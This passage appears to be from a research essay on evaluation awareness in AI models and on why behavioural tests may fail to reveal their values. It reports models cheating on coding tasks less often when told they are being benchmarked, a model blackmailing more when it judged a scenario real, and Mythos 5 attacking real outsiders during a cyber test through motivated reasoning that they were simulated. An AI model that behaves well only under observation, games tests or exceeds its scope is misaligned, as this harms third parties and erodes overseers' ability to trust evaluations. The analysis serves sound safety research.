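- There are two different hypotheses whose policies agree on H_E and differ elsewhere.

No behavioural test using E can therefore distinguish these two hypotheses, however many times it is run. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the observer's inputs and the agent's responses, averaged over the signals that occur in the test. The procedure fixes the inputs, and the responses are equally likely under both hypotheses, so every record is equally likely under both.

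The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion. The proof would also work for agents with no test awareness, since two policies that agree on everything the observer sees always produce the same records. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. Test awareness makes the third assumption plausible. Without test awareness, an observer could reasonably expect an agent to treat a real change like a similar one in a test. An agent that can recognise tests might treat the two changes differently, however similar they are.

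The theorem's assumption about policies is realistic, since Santos-Grueiro built a small language model that behaved differently depending on whether the prompt marked the situation as an evaluation or as deployment. The theorem also assumes that the observer has only the inputs and outputs from the test, so it doesn't cover evidence from the model's activations or from records of real use.

A simulation in the paper shows how large the difference can be. Two agents cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. In 100,000 test runs each, they failed about equally often, the first 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In an environment where a cue from the tests was missing half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

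Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far conduct can differ between tests and deployment. Let R be the regime, with tests and deployment equally likely, and let Z be everything the agent can observe. The largest possible difference in the probability of any action is at most

√(2 × I(Z; R)),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much Z reveals about R. Suppose the agent's only clue correctly indicates the regime 60% of the time. Then I is about 0.02 (using natural logarithms), and no action can be more than 20 percentage points more common in deployment than in tests. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points. To bring the limit down to one point, the clue would have to be right only about 50.5% of the time. Z also includes the tasks themselves, so a test made up of unusually easy changes gives the agent a clue too.

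### What tests can still establish

Tests are still useful despite the theorem. Santos-Grueiro stresses that they can reveal violations, identify specific ways a system fails, and establish limits on how it behaves within the tested range. If the reviewing agent holds all 300 faulty changes in a test, the observer can be 95% confident that it would ship no more than about 1% of such changes under the same conditions. If it ships even one, the claim that it never ships faulty changes is false.

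Both conclusions are about behavior. To infer the agent's values, the observer must also know what the agent thought was at stake. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends treating a passed test as evidence that the system belongs to a class of policies that comply under the test conditions, though some policies in that class may behave badly under other conditions.

### How often models suspect a test

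Recent figures are high, although they measure different things. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering a possibility isn't the same as believing it, so this figure doesn't measure t. But the agent that dislikes faults only in tests needed a t of only just over 1/4 to behave well.

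Anthropic's November 2026 system card (safety testing report) for Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

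These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that the card includes little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This matters because the 43% could include cases from both rows of the table, some in which the model behaved better because it suspected a test and some in which it behaved worse because it thought nothing was real.

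A model's responses are an unreliable guide to whether it suspects a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. In every model, a probe on the activations of at least one layer could distinguish test prompts from ordinary user prompts fairly well. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test. An observer who searches transcripts for stated suspicions could therefore miss most cases in which a model suspects a test.

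A probe may pick up something more superficial than a belief that the model is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to judge whether conversations came from tests, and 24 did better than chance. The best model scored 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.819. When the researchers separated the style of the prompts from their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well turned out to be recognising the format of benchmarks.

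### Whether the belief changes what models do

Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models harmful requests with different descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18% of the original requests, 12% when told that the situation was real, and 13% when told that a grader would assess the response. We would expect an agent that dislikes real harm to be more cautious when told that the situation is real, and one that dislikes failing tests to be more cautious when told about a grader. The averages don't show whether the same models became more cautious in both cases.

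Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment placed models in fictional companies where they could resort to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it said the scenario was real than when it said it was in a test. But the model reached these conclusions on its own, so something else in a run could have influenced both its conclusion and its behavior. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the model's belief themselves and comparing how it behaves.

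*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models had an opportunity to cheat on a programming task. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative. The experiment also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of believing it is a test, because the added sentence may also have made the model think about its conduct.

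*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The conflicting findings may all be correct. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of test awareness across models and found that only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant, so a model that recognises tests well doesn't necessarily change its behaviour in them.

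### When a model says that nobody real is involved

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the challenge. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

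If Mythos 5 believed the maintainer wasn't real, its conduct would fit an agent that dislikes harming people but was mistaken about the state of its environment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work from just before the attack. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The researchers then let the model continue in a simulated environment, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

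After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An agent that dislikes real harm enough to avoid it should have stopped once it believed the harm was real. So perhaps the answers didn't reflect the belief behind the attack, or perhaps Mythos 5 gave the harm little weight compared with finishing its task. It may also have had no single set of values that guided both its answers and its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they don't know enough about the training to check. These follow-up runs also really were simulated, which complicates the interpretation. The researchers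 think this didn't much affect their findings about Mythos 5, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

They also conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". They list 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too.

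This is a problem for almost all the methods of inferring values considered so far, because they assume that an agent's beliefs come only from its prior and its evidence, not from what it wants. If an agent tends to believe whatever makes its task permissible, its beliefs depend partly on its values. An observer who attributes the harm to a false belief would then miss the reason the agent held that belief.

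Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose of the test 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, so the newer models' good conduct fits both hypotheses in the top row of the table.

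GPT-6 Astra's results belong in the bottom row. It attempted an attack in 32% of runs, and in 89% it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have been willing to harm outsiders, or it may have thought there were none. Either way, the attacks were outside the scope of its instructions, so the test revealed a violation.

The people running a test can also cause mistaken beliefs of this kind. Anthropic reports four earlier incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real can do harm when it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad conduct in tests as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, especially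 since some models also say this in deployment.

### Ways to reduce the ambiguity

More realistic tests give the agent fewer clues, which lowers the limit on how much its conduct can differ between tests and deployment. This approach assumes that the test designers know which clues matter and that the tests cover the situations that arise in real use. Even a perfectly realistic test doesn't remove the agent's suspicion; it only makes t the same in both settings. If the agent with L_test = 4 and L_real = 0 always thinks there is an even chance that it is in a test, it will hold the risky change everywhere. The test then predicts its conduct correctly but doesn't reveal that the agent doesn't mind real faults and would start shipping risky changes if it became convinced that a situation was real.

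Evidence from deployment avoids the question of whether a test resembles real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release can't be the main basis for controlling such systems, and that control should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. It notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. After the four incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan of its records had flagged, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

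This approach assumes that the first serious failure will be small enough to survive and that somebody will notice it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident. Rare, high-stakes situations may also never come up during a gradual release. And a deployed system may still think it is being tested, so its deployment records don't necessarily show what it would do if it were sure it wasn't.

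The remaining approach is to measure or change the belief inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. In the terms used above, this lowers t directly, without the observer having to convince the agent of anything. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for developers, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason. Heidari and colleagues mention an evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one frontier model because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

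This works only if the adjustment changes the belief that drives the model's choices without changing its values. Hua and colleagues could check the result because they had trained the model to behave differently in tests and knew how it behaved outside them. With an ordinary model, nobody knows this in advance. If the model behaves worse after the adjustment, it may have been behaving well only because it suspected a test, or the adjustment may have made it less cautious generally. Heidari and colleagues found that pushing activations towards the "test" side made three models mention tests more often, while pushing them the other way didn't consistently reduce such mentions, which were already rare.

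Developers can also try to make the belief irrelevant. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, L_test and L_real would be equal, and the model's behavior in tests would be a good guide to its behavior elsewhere. But to confirm that they are equal, the observer would have to compare the model's choices at different values of t, which requires a reliable way to change what the model believes.
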